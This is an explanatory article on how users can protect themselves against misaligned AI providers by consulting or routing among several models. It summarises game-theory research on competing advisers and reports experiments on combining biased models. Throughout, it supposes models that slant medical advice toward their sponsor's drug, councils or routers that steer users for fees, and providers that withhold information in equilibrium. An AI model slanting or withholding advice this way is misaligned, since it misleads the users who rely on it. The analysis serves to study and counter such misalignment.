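# Consulting and routing among several AI models as protection against misaligned providers

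## What does it mean to consult or route among several AI models?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each of these companies is a *provider*, meaning that it trains a model and decides how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses and how it leans on contested questions. Anyone who asks only one model relies on one company's decisions, and can tell little from a single answer about whether those decisions suit them.

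A user can spread that reliance in two ways. *Consultation* means putting one question to several models and using more than one of the answers. *Routing* means using a rule to send each request to one of several models; the *router* is the software or company that applies the rule. Businesses often route to save money. The Indian Express attributes the demand partly to companies that want to limit their AI spending by sending simple tasks to cheap models and complex ones to expensive models. Routing that saves money may do nothing to protect the user against a *misaligned provider*, one whose model serves aims other than the user's, by design or by accident.

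### A doctor and rival drug makers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory paper about users who face several self-interested AI companies, describes a hypothetical doctor in the near future who consults AI models about diagnosis and treatment. She wants the best treatment for her patients. Other things being equal, each model favours the better treatment, but it also favours the drug made by the company that built or financed it.

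Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, drug A's benefit to a patient would be 0.70 and drug B's would be 0.60, and that each drug maker's model adds 0.20 to the score of its maker's drug. The model from A's maker then scores the two drugs at 0.90 and 0.60 and recommends A, which happens to be right. The model from B's maker scores them at 0.70 and 0.80 and recommends B. If A were better by more than 0.20, both models would recommend it. A bias of this size therefore changes the advice only when the drugs are fairly close, which is probably when a doctor most wants advice.

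Averaging the two models' scores gives drug A 0.80 and drug B 0.70. Both are 0.10 above their true scores, so the order and the gap between them are correct. Collina and colleagues argue more generally that because each drug has a single manufacturer, whatever one model adds in its sponsor's favour counts against the other sponsors, and the slants cancel in a simple average. This requires every relevant drug company to have a model in the market. The doctor also can't calculate the average, because she sees two contradictory recommendations, each with plausible reasons, instead of the scores.

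### One question, three arrangements

Suppose she types a single question: which drug should this patient get?

In the simplest arrangement, she puts the question to several models herself and reads every answer. She chooses the models, so she can make sure their sponsors are rivals, and she can see any disagreement for herself. Arena, a website for comparing models, offers this in its Side by Side mode. According to HKU SPACE, a continuing-education school in Hong Kong, the user picks two specific models, gives both the same prompt and compares the responses.

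It matters that the doctor chooses the models herself. Arena also has a Battle Mode, where the site supplies two anonymous models and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, names them only after the user has voted for one of the answers. Anonymity makes the ranking of models fairer, but it is less useful to a doctor who wants to know, while she reads, which drug maker is behind the advice.

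Reading the models' answers is the simplest form of consultation. Collina and colleagues write that the user can also ask follow-up questions of whichever model gave the most promising answer, or show that answer to the other models and ask for criticism. For example, the doctor might paste the case for drug B into the model from drug A's maker, which has a commercial interest in its model being good at finding flaws in that case.

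A doctor who consults each provider separately pays each one or uses its free version. A comparison site needs another source of revenue. Arena explains in its *FAQ* that it sells evaluations of AI models to enterprises, developers and the model labs themselves, so some of the companies it compares are also its customers. It also collects users' prompts and may share them with providers after removing identifying details.

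A *council* saves the user some of this reading. It is a product that sends one question to several models and merges or tabulates their answers. The model that reads the other models' answers and writes the combined result is the *synthesiser*. Microsoft offers a council inside Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a summary then sets out where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds that the other doesn't.

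Either the user or the company that runs the council may choose the models. Microsoft's version pairs GPT with Claude, while Mint reports that Perplexity's product of the same name lets the subscriber select three models. The models' answers go to the synthesiser first, so the doctor learns only as much about their disagreement as the summary includes, unless she opens the full answers, which both products allow. If she reads only the summary, she relies on one more model to compare the answers, and that model also has a provider. She pays the company that runs the council, through a Copilot licence in Microsoft's case, rather than each provider separately.

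A router passes her question to one model and returns that model's answer. It may well choose a better model than she would have picked, but no other model answers, so there is no disagreement to see.

### Whose models does the router choose from?

An *in-house router* belongs to a provider and chooses only among that provider's own models. The free version of Google's Gemini app currently uses one. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported on 9 October that users without a paid plan can no longer switch models by hand. Instead, a setting called "Auto" chooses for them. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini’s free tier now forces users into automatic model selection*, Auto sends most everyday prompts to a model called Flash-Lite, and those that seem to need more reasoning to Flash or Pro. If users turn Auto off, every answer comes from Flash-Lite.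 They can still set how much effort the model puts into an answer.

Google trained all three models. If all of a provider's models share a slant, its in-house router cannot reduce that slant, however well it matches models to questions. The provider also collects whatever the user pays and pays to run whichever model it selects.

OpenAI is not moving in Google's direction. ChatGPT also had automatic routing, but many users found it opaque when it first launched, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that most paying users now set the level of thinking themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, the fast Instant setting no longer moves up to a higher thinking level automatically, except in workspaces with specialised medical routing. OpenAI could therefore still be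 routing a hospital doctor's requests.

A *marketplace router* is a company that sells access to many providers' models through one account and can choose among them. The best-known is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe confirmed buying in August 2026. The Indian Express compares it to a retail store with a single bill. OpenRouter's *Model routing* describes its Auto Router, which rates each request, weighs that rating against live prices and benchmark results, and picks one model from those the user's settings permit. The doctor could exclude any model she distrusts and see in the response which model produced it.

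She pays that model's normal price, and OpenRouter adds no routing fee or markup. It charges customers 5.5 per cent when they buy credit, with a minimum of 80 cents, so it collects $5.50 on a $100 purchase whichever models the customer then uses.

A *host*, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, can also stand between the doctor and the provider. The host need not be the company that trained the model, because some providers publish their finished models for others to run. The sample settings in Nous Research's *Provider routing*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent software, allow requests for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to go to either Moonshot itself or the hosting company Together. Requests for GPT-6 Astra go only to OpenAI.

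OpenRouter's router first picks a model, and a separate step then picks a host, which OpenRouter calls a "provider". By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, the second step spreads requests across the available hosts, with priority to low prices. The distinction between model and host matters to anyone who wants a second opinion, because the same Kimi model on two hosts gives answers shaped by the same Moonshot training, unless a host has altered the model.

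### Four ways an answer can go wrong

How much the doctor gains from comparison depends on what is wrong with the answer she has.

The answer may contain a *random error*. For example, a model might misread the patient's kidney function in one conversation and get it right in the next, with no bias towards any particular drug. Second opinions deal with such errors well, even when they come from the same provider. If three models each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. When one model is wrong, the other two will usually both contradict it.

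The arithmetic no longer holds if the models make the same mistakes. Models have *correlated errors* when they tend to go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Suppose the unfavourable trials of a drug were never published. Every model that learned from the published literature will overrate that drug, and the doctor will find three models in agreement. If their errors overlap completely, the majority is wrong ten per cent of the time, as often as one model alone, and she gets no warning. The agreement may even make her more confident. Asking another model of the same kind cannot reveal a shared error; she would need other evidence, such as the unpublished trial records.

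Models can also share an error because of their sponsors' interests. If the best treatment is an old generic drug that none of the sponsors sells, every model is slanted towards some other treatment. The models may then disagree about A and B while none of them recommends the generic.

A *slant particular to one provider* differs from both. It pushes the model's advice in the same direction every time, so asking the same model again brings the same advice, and this consistency can be mistaken for reliability. A rival's model can expose the slant by disagreeing, but the disagreement does not tell the doctor which model is slanted. In the numerical example, both were slanted, and one was still right. But she now knows that the choice between A and B is open to dispute, and she can ask each model for the evidence behind its recommendation.

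Commercial sponsorship is only one source of such slants. Collina and colleagues point to existing concern that designers train language models to move users towards the designers' own politics. They also consider providers who sincerely try to match their users' aims but fail because training is hard to control. A rival's model is still a useful check if these providers err in different directions, but not if they all err in the same one.

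The remaining danger is *steering*, which happens when an intermediary directs users to an option because it pays the intermediary. Suppose the company behind a council accepts a fee from B's maker, so its synthesiser puts B at the top of the summary and omits one model's warning about side effects. The models may all have answered well, and testing them would not reveal the steering because it happened after they answered. The doctor could catch it by reading the full answers or by asking the models directly, but a second question to the same council could be steered in the same way. Steering by a router is harder for her to detect because she sees only one answer and has no others to compare it with.

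If A's model and B's model contradict each other once, the doctor can't tell whether the cause is a random error or a slant. She can separate the two to some extent by asking each model several times in different words, since a slant will persist across the answers and random errors won't. That test works on models whose behaviour is already fixed, but companies can anticipate comparison when they train their models. A drug maker that expects the doctor to consult its rivals may train a different model than it would if it expected to be her only adviser. This raises the questions of when comparison protects her and, if a council or a router compares or chooses for her, who oversees it.

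## When does competition make misaligned providers serve the user?

In economics, *Bayesian persuasion* is the study of how a well-informed adviser can influence someone who knows that the adviser is biased. The results are discouraging when there is only one adviser, but much better when there are several who want different things. The results for several advisers explain how a user might get good advice from a group of companies even if none of them is on her side.

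### One biased adviser

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3, so the judge would acquit if she learned nothing more.

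The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law he must report the full result, so he can't lie, but he can choose a test that suits him. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. His best choice is a test that comes out "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees a "guilty" result is then exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and why the prosecutor chose this test.

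The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she could acquit everyone and be right in 70 of 100 cases. With it, she correctly acquits 40 people, correctly convicts 30 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70 cases.

The prosecutor has to choose his test before he knows its result, and he can't suppress the result afterwards. The corresponding assumption about AI, called *commitment*, is that a provider fixes how its model will answer before the user's question arrives. A company does roughly this when it finishes training a model and releases it.

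*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) works out how much a user can gain from a single misaligned AI. In its model, the user has to guess the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The AI knows all the answers but aims to make her guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, she does no better than by guessing from the base rates. If they are related, she may gain something, but never more than half of what she would have scored alone. In the most favourable case the paper constructs, she gains about 26 per cent.

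### Adding an opponent

Suppose the defendant now has a lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. If this lawyer were the judge's only source of evidence, he would present none, because she acquits by default. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) analyzes a trial in which both lawyers choose their tests simultaneously and the judge sees all the results. This trial has only one *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The judge learns the truth about every defendant in that equilibrium.

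The prosecutor's preferred test no longer guarantees 60 convictions, because the defence lawyer can order a second test for the 60 people with a "guilty" result. If the second test separates the 30 innocent people from the 30 guilty ones, convictions fall to 30.

The same reasoning rules out any other partial disclosure. Suppose the evidence leaves the judge with some doubt about a group of defendants. The defence lawyer gains by resolving the doubt if she is inclined to convict them, since some will then go free, and the prosecutor gains by resolving it if she is inclined to acquit them, since some will then go to prison. So while any doubt remains, one of the lawyers wants to reveal more, and the other can't withdraw what has been revealed. The judge therefore decides every case correctly, even though neither lawyer cares about justice.

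This depends on each lawyer being able to add to whatever the other discloses. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example of two drug companies that can each reveal only how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug's chance of working well is above 50 per cent.

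If neither company reveals its results, each sells to 25 per cent of the market. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20 per cent and the other sells to 40 per cent, because the results are bad four times in five and customers then go to the rival. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, they would reveal everything. But if each could also publish results about its rival's drug, it would want to, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

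When all the AI models can draw on the published literature, the situation is closer to the courtroom, because a model from one drug maker can discuss the other maker's drug as readily as its own. It is closer to the second case when the evidence is in unpublished trials that only the manufacturer holds.

The courtroom result also assumes that the lawyers can coordinate the chance errors in their tests however they like. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies advisers whose tests can err independently. If there are only two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, and the advisers' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium still reveals the truth, provided at least one adviser's payoff depends non-trivially on what the listener learns.

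Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), which shares its title with the paper on drug companies, compared one sender with two competing senders who disclosed information publicly and in turn. Single senders chose noisy tests, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed their suggestions. Two senders revealed more information in total than one did.

### From two lawyers to several AI companies

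AI companies rarely have exactly opposite interests. They usually share some aims with the user and some with one another. Collina and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the doctor and drug makers, built their theory for such mixed interests.

A user, such as a doctor deciding which drug to prescribe, has to choose an action. How good each action is depends on a fact about the world that she does not know. Her *utility* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for her, given her action and the fact. Each provider has its own utility, which depends on the same two things. This setup assumes that a drug maker cares about what the doctor prescribes and gets no separate reward for being the adviser who persuaded her. The models all have the same information, including some that the doctor lacks. She may also have information that they lack, for instance from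 examining the patient.

Events happen in this order:

1. The providers simultaneously commit to how their models will respond at every point in any conversation.
2. The user learns how each model behaves and decides how to question the models and how to use their answers.
3. A particular case arises. The user sees her part of the information and the models receive theirs.
4. The user talks to each model separately and acts, and everyone receives the resulting utility.

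The theory covers one user, or many users who want the same thing. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), covers users whose aims differ.

The central condition is *market alignment*. It allows every provider to be badly misaligned, provided that some weighted average of their utilities comes close to the user's. Write u for the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of k providers, a for the action and y for the unknown fact. The market is aligned to within ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and every y

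|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The constant doesn't change which option is best, because it adds the same amount to every option. The number ε, called the *alignment error*, measures the largest remaining gap, so a single exception can make ε large even in a market that suits the user on nearly all questions.

The user does not need to know the weights, and she never calculates the average. It only describes how the providers' interests relate to hers, and her protection comes from what each provider gains by responding to its rivals. In the earlier example, by contrast, averaging two models' scores was a way of combining their answers so that their biases cancelled.

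### Why the user loses at most 2ε

Let P be the average utility the user would get from a single perfectly aligned model, which has exactly her aims and the same information as the others. Collina and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that she gets at least P − 2ε from the misaligned providers in every Nash equilibrium.

The theorem also requires that if one provider switched to answering as the perfectly aligned model would, the user would make the same decisions regardless of which provider had switched. This condition holds if the aligned model could teach her which action is best given everything she and the models know, because she would then take that action whichever provider told her.

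The proof compares the equilibrium with what would happen if one provider switched. V is the weighted sum w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ, N(·) is the average value of a quantity in the equilibrium, and S(·) is its average after the switch.

1. After the switch the user could ignore every other provider and rely on the one that had switched. That would give her P, so her best use of all the models gives her at least as much: S(u) ≥ P.

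2. In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching. For every provider i, therefore, S(Uᵢ) ≤ N(Uᵢ).

3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight and add them up. Because the outcome after the switch is the same whoever makes it, all the left-hand sides describe the same situation, and the sum is S(V) ≤ N(V).

4. By market alignment, V is never more than ε away from u − c. So S(V) is at least S(u) − c − ε, which by step 1 is at least P − c − ε. In the same way, N(V) is at most N(u) − c + ε.

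5. Putting these together gives P − c − ε ≤ N(u) − c + ε. The constant cancels, which leaves N(u) ≥ P − 2ε.

The argument is simplest when ε is zero. Suppose the user were doing worse than she would with an aligned model. Better advice from any one provider would then raise her utility, which would also raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities. An average can rise only if at least one of its parts does, so at least one provider would gain from giving the better advice. That provider would switch, assuming it takes its rivals into account when deciding how to train its model, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

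P is limited by what the models know, so it can be lower than the utility of a user who knows everything. If all the models learned from the same incomplete trial records, a perfectly aligned model would also have only those records, and the doctor is guaranteed no more than that model could provide.

Market alignment is enough to protect the user, but competition can also work without it, as in a courtroom. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Any weighted average of their utilities therefore gives acquittal the same value in both cases. For the judge, acquittal is worth 1 if the defendant is innocent and 0 if he is guilty, so the average must be off by at least 0.5 in one case, and ε is 0.5. A perfectly aligned adviser would give her a utility of 1, so Theorem 1 guarantees her only 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, but in Gentzkow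 and Kamenica's trial she always learns the truth.

### Users who make mistakes, and users who choose one model

Theorem 1 assumes a user who questions the models in the best possible way and always picks the action that looks best. Theorem 5 assumes a simpler user, who honestly reports in each round of conversation how good she currently thinks each option is. At the end she usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes picks another, and the worse an option looks, the less likely she is to pick it.

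She too gets close to the best result that all the available information allows. In addition to 2ε, she loses something for her occasional poor choices and for the errors that remain in her estimates after the conversation. The theorem requires her information to overlap with the models' information, in the sense that hers is less useful to someone who already has theirs. Two noisy readings of the same quantity meet this condition, but two halves of a password don't, because each half is useless without the other.

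The formula behind Theorem 5 gives very weak guarantees for conversations of realistic length. Even with only two options, the allowance for errors in the doctor's estimates exceeds 1, the highest possible utility, until the conversation has lasted about 20 billion rounds. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show how well a doctor would do after ten questions.

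Theorem 6 is closer to how organisations buy software. The user tests all the models, picks the one that would serve her best on average over the questions she expects to ask, and then uses only that one. A hospital does roughly this when it tries out several models and signs a contract with one. In equilibrium she again gets at least P − 2ε, and this time the result needs no assumption about what an aligned model could teach her.

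This is because her way of choosing supplies the missing condition. If she were getting less than P − 2ε, any provider that switched to answering as an aligned model would become her best option, and she would select it. The result would be the same whichever provider switched, so the argument of Theorem 1 applies and at least one provider would gain by switching. Market alignment also only has to hold for outcomes that could arise in an equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned model, so the drug makers' preferences about a treatment no doctor would ever choose don't matter.

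After this user signs her contract, she reads only one model's answers and sees no disagreement between models. She is protected because she tested the models before signing, when any provider could have won her contract by offering something better. A router could in principle do this testing for her, but the theorem assumes that whoever chooses the model picks the best one for her.

### Two drugs, and the option of prescribing neither

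The drug makers illustrate what a positive ε means. Suppose each maker's utility is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus b if the doctor prescribes that maker's drug. In the table, "benefit" means the patient's benefit from the option in that row.

| The doctor's choice | Utility of A's maker | Utility of B's maker | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | benefit + b | benefit | benefit + b/2 |
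| Drug B | benefit | benefit + b | benefit + b/2 |
| No drug | benefit | benefit | benefit |

If the two drugs are the only options, the average exceeds the patient's benefit by b/2 for either drug. Subtracting this constant from the average gives the doctor's utility, so ε is zero. In equilibrium, she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, however large the bonus.

The option "no drug" changes this, because it earns neither maker a bonus. The average now exceeds the benefit by b/2 for each drug but equals it for "no drug", and the same constant has to correct both. The best choice is to subtract b/4, which leaves the average b/4 too high for the drugs and b/4 too low for "no drug", so ε is b/4. Unequal weights increase ε, because they push the excess for one of the drugs above b/2. With the earlier bonus of 0.20, ε is 0.05, and the guarantee falls to 0.10 below what an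 aligned model would provide.

That 0.10 is the most she can lose in equilibrium. To illustrate how she could lose with an invented case, suppose that one patient in five badly needs treatment and would get a benefit of 0.80 from a suitable drug but only 0.20 without one. The other four would do slightly better without a drug (0.70) than with one (0.62). The models can tell which patients need treatment, but the doctor can't. Only she knows which of the two drugs suits each patient, which she can tell from their other medicines. Each drug suits half the patients.

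If neither model reveals who needs treatment, the doctor does best to prescribe for everyone. The average benefit is then 0.656, compared with 0.60 if she prescribed for no one. If she knew who needed treatment, she would prescribe for one patient in five, and the average benefit would be 0.72. But the makers do better when she doesn't know. Each then supplies half the prescriptions, so its utility is 0.656 plus half the bonus of 0.2, or 0.756. If she knew, each would supply a tenth of the patients, and its utility would be 0.74. Neither maker gains by having its model reveal who needs treatment, so withholding this information is an equilibrium, and patients lose 0.064 on average.

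The two makers would not stay silent about needless prescriptions if each model knew which drug suited which patient. A's maker has no stake in selling drug B, so it would gain by pointing out when a patient about to receive B needs no drug, and B's maker would do the same for patients about to receive A. They stay silent only because neither can expose the other's needless prescriptions without exposing its own.

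Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2016 paper has two further examples of rivals with a common interest. One is the trial of a confessed terrorist, where the question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers would prefer terrorist organisations not to learn about the CIA's methods. The judge still learns everything if the lawyers care about this only a little, but learns nothing from them if they care very much. In between, she may end the trial only 75 per cent sure of the answer, for example, and neither lawyer will want to make her surer.

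In the other example, two firms advertise competing products. Either both products are bad, only the second firm's is good, or both are good. The customer always learns whether the products differ in quality, because one of the firms gains from telling her. If they are equal, she may never learn whether they are good or bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. AI providers could be in the same position on questions such as whether to use an AI model at all for a given task. They compete over which model the user chooses, but each may prefer that she choose some model rather than none.

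### What the experiments tested

Market alignment could also arise among the sincere but imperfect providers mentioned earlier, if each one's model departs from the user's aims in an independent, random way. Collina and colleagues prove that an equal-weight average of many such models would be close to those aims. With three options and two possible states of the world, their formula requires about 275 independent models for 95 per cent certainty that ε is 0.1 or less. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

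Their first experiments imitated such failed attempts with a single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. They prompted it to judge as an ordinary person with common sense and had it score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection. These scores represented the user's utility. A larger model then reworded the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version. Each version represented a misaligned provider. A second experiment did the same with film ratings from the MovieLens database, but used real viewers' average ratings as the user's utility.

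The researchers then looked for the non-negative weights that brought a combination of the versions closest to the target. On the data used for fitting, the best combination can't do worse than the best single version, because putting all the weight on that version is one of the options. They therefore measured the error on data they had held back.

| Experiment | Weights free to add up to anything | Weights that add up to 1 |
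|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 52% less error than the best single version | 52% less |
| MovieLens | 75% less | 71% less |

These percentages are reductions in squared error. A 52 per cent reduction shrinks the typical error by about a third, and a 75 per cent reduction halves it. The combinations with free weights used only about 18 of the 100 versions for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

The simple average did badly, and for MovieLens it was worse than the best single version. If the versions' errors had been independent and in random directions, averaging 100 versions would have removed nearly all the error, so the versions must have had errors in common. A good weighted combination still existed, but the researchers needed the viewers' actual ratings to find it, and a user who averages several models' answers has no such ratings.

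To get more variety, the researchers also wrote prompts for characters with different outlooks, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or a fan of action films and a fan of romances for the ratings. The results were similar.

These experiments show that flawed advisers can be combined into a good one, but they are weak evidence about rival companies. All the versions were the same model with different instructions, so they shared whatever slant OpenAI's training had given it. In the ETHICS experiment the target also came from that model, so any slant the two shared would not count as an error. No version had a product to sell. Finding out whether the commercial or political slants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offset one another would require comparing those companies' models.

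A further test used nine language models and OpinionQA, a set of survey questions on American social and political issues with answers from real respondents and from the models. For each of 50 randomly chosen respondents per survey, the researchers measured how closely a weighted combination of the models' opinions could match that person's answers. The best combination with unconstrained weights consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is better evidence about a market because the models were different and the targets were real people. But the models were only answering opinion polls, and the test gave them no incentive to influence what respondents believed.

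All of these tests measured the average error, but the theorems' guarantee depends on ε, the largest error for any action in any state. A combination that matches a person's views on most questions could still be badly wrong on one, so a 52 per cent fall in average squared error doesn't mean that ε has halved.

The last experiment simulated the competition itself, using the version in which the user picks one model. It used two tables of invented utilities with five providers each, and a third table from MovieLens in which six groups of fans, one for each genre, acted as providers for the average viewer. At the start, each provider offered the rule that suited it best, and the user chose the best offer for her. The providers she had not chosen then took turns making a new offer whenever they could find one better for both her and themselves.

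One of the invented tables shows how competition can help the user. In each of three states of the world, one option is worth 0.92 to her. That option is worth 0.95 to one of the five providers and 0.10 to the other four, and the provider that favors it is different in each state. A compromise option is worth 0.78 to her and 0.70 to every provider in every state. If the states are equally likely and each offer names one option per state, the competition can go as follows.

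| Provider making the offer | States in which the user gets her best option | User's average utility | Average utility of the provider making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Third | 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Each new offer benefits the provider that makes it. The second provider, for example, would have received only 0.50 if it had not countered the first one's offer. Yet all five end up worse off than if they had kept to the compromise, which would have given each of them 0.70. The process resembles a price war, except that the providers compete by offering better advice instead of lower prices.

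For all three tables, the researchers varied the number of providers from one up to five or six and also calculated the worst equilibrium for the user. Her utility never fell below the theoretical minimum and was usually above it. In a few cases it equaled the minimum even though ε was above zero, so no better general guarantee is possible. For about a quarter of the provider groups in the MovieLens table, the back-and-forth of offers left her better off than the worst equilibrium would have. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly increased her utility.

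Unlike the reworded prompts and the polled models, the providers in these simulations responded to one another. But they were rows of numbers that followed the theory's rules, with at most six states and nine options. The simulations could confirm the calculations and show that even small markets benefit from competition, but they couldn't show that an AI company would retrain its model to give better advice because a rival had done so.

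## Which assumptions does that protection depend on?

Theorem 1 guarantees that the user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that market alignment holds. Its proof also assumes that providers respond to one another, serve users who all want the same thing, fix their models' behaviour in advance and don't collude, and that the user interprets every answer correctly. Any of these assumptions could fail in a real market.

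### Providers that ignore their rivals

In an appendix, Collina and colleagues work out what happens if each provider designs its model as though the user had no other adviser. Their example is another trial, in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The utilities are as follows.

| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
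| Acquits a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row the judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so market alignment holds with no error. (The definition asks for weights that add up to 1, but Theorem 1 works with any total.)

Suppose there are 90 defendants, 60 of them guilty. A prosecutor who believes he is the only adviser presents no evidence, because the judge convicts everyone by default. A defence lawyer who believes he is the only adviser orders a test that clears all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. The judge is then exactly undecided about the 60 people the test cleared. In this example she acquits when undecided, so she acquits those 60 and convicts the other 30.

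After hearing from both lawyers, she gets 60 of her 90 verdicts right. Without any evidence, she would have convicted all 90 and also been right 60 times. Her average utility is 5/3 either way, compared with 2 if she knew the truth.

If the lawyers knew about each other, neither would stop there. The prosecutor would gain from a second test that got most of the 60 cleared people convicted, including innocent ones, and the defence lawyer would then gain from a test that freed the innocent. As long as any verdict is wrong, one of them gains by adding evidence, so in equilibrium the judge gets every verdict right. The lawyers' reactions to each other protect her, so consulting several models doesn't give you the same protection unless their makers also compete with each other.

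Consultation can still help when providers ignore one another. The doctor's average of two slanted scores put the drugs in the right order, although neither drug maker had adjusted to the other. But that depended on the slants happening to cancel, which market alignment alone doesn't ensure.

If most of a company's customers use only its model, the company has little reason to design it for the few who compare several. Collina and colleagues expect the benefits of competition to grow as AI companies focus more on market incentives and AI systems get better at strategic reasoning. A hospital that tells providers it will test their models before signing a contract probably gives them a stronger reason to respond than a doctor who asks three chatbots without telling the providers.

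### Users who want different things

In their sequel on personalisation, Collina and colleagues allow many users with different aims. As in Theorem 6, each user tests the models and then uses only one. The outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

In the *personalised game*, each provider fixes a separate way of answering each user, and each user sees only how the models treat that user. Chatbots that remember past conversations or build a profile of the account holder come close to this. In the *anonymous game*, each provider fixes one way of answering everyone. This describes a model that anyone can download, or one that users can query without revealing who they are.

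*Weak market alignment* extends the earlier condition to many users. It requires each provider's utility to split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. For provider j and user i,

Uⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ  and  uᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ,

where Fⱼᵢ measures how much provider j likes user i's action aᵢ when the state is y, and λⱼᵢ is how much weight the provider puts on that user. None of the weights is negative. Call the largest errors in the two approximations ε_P and ε_U.

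Under this condition, every user in the personalised game gets at least

Pᵢ − 2ε_U − 2ε_P Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ

in every equilibrium (Theorem 3.1). Pᵢ is what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. The guarantee holds because a provider can improve its answers to one user without changing anyone else's. It is weaker for people the providers care little about, because a small λⱼᵢ magnifies the error ε_P. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, so additional misaligned companies do no damage by entering the market.

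Collina and colleagues compare this to the classic result that prices fall when rival firms can charge each customer a different price, because the firms compete for each customer. With only one adviser, personalisation can instead hurt listeners, because private messages let the adviser exploit each of them separately.

### When anonymous models tell users nothing

Theorem 4.1 shows that the anonymous game can go badly wrong even if weak market alignment holds exactly. In an invented example of the construction, a mineral deposit lies at one of ten equally likely sites, and each of two mining companies, North and South, either drills at one site or stays out. Drilling at the right site is worth 0.90 to a company, staying out is worth 0.10, and drilling at a wrong site is worth nothing. A blind guess is therefore worth 0.09 on average, slightly less than staying out.

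Two AI providers both know where the deposit is. One gets 0.25 if North finds it and 0.75 if South stays out. The other gets 0.25 if South finds it and 0.75 if North stays out.

If neither model reveals the site, both companies stay out and each provider gets a utility of 0.75. If one provider revealed it, both companies would find out and drill, and that provider's utility would fall to 0.25. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each company gets 0.10 instead of the 0.90 it would have gotten with an aligned model.

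The providers can't keep up this silence in the personalised game, because each gains by telling only the company it favours. Both companies therefore find the deposit, although both providers end up with 0.25.

Under anonymity, full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If both models reveal the site, neither provider can keep it secret by making its own model withhold it, because the companies would turn to the other model. But both providers prefer the equilibrium in which neither model reveals the site.

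*Strong market alignment* restores a guarantee. It requires each provider's utility to be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user to have positive weight in at least one provider's sum. If the models can also reveal everything they know, each user loses at most 2ε/λ compared with the aligned benchmark, where ε is the error in that approximation and λ is the largest weight any provider gives her (Theorem 4.3). If conversations are too limited for full disclosure, a provider can use the first round to ask each user what kind of user she is, then tailor the rest of the conversation to her answer (Theorem 4.4). Users have no reason to lie, and asking takes one round of conversation.

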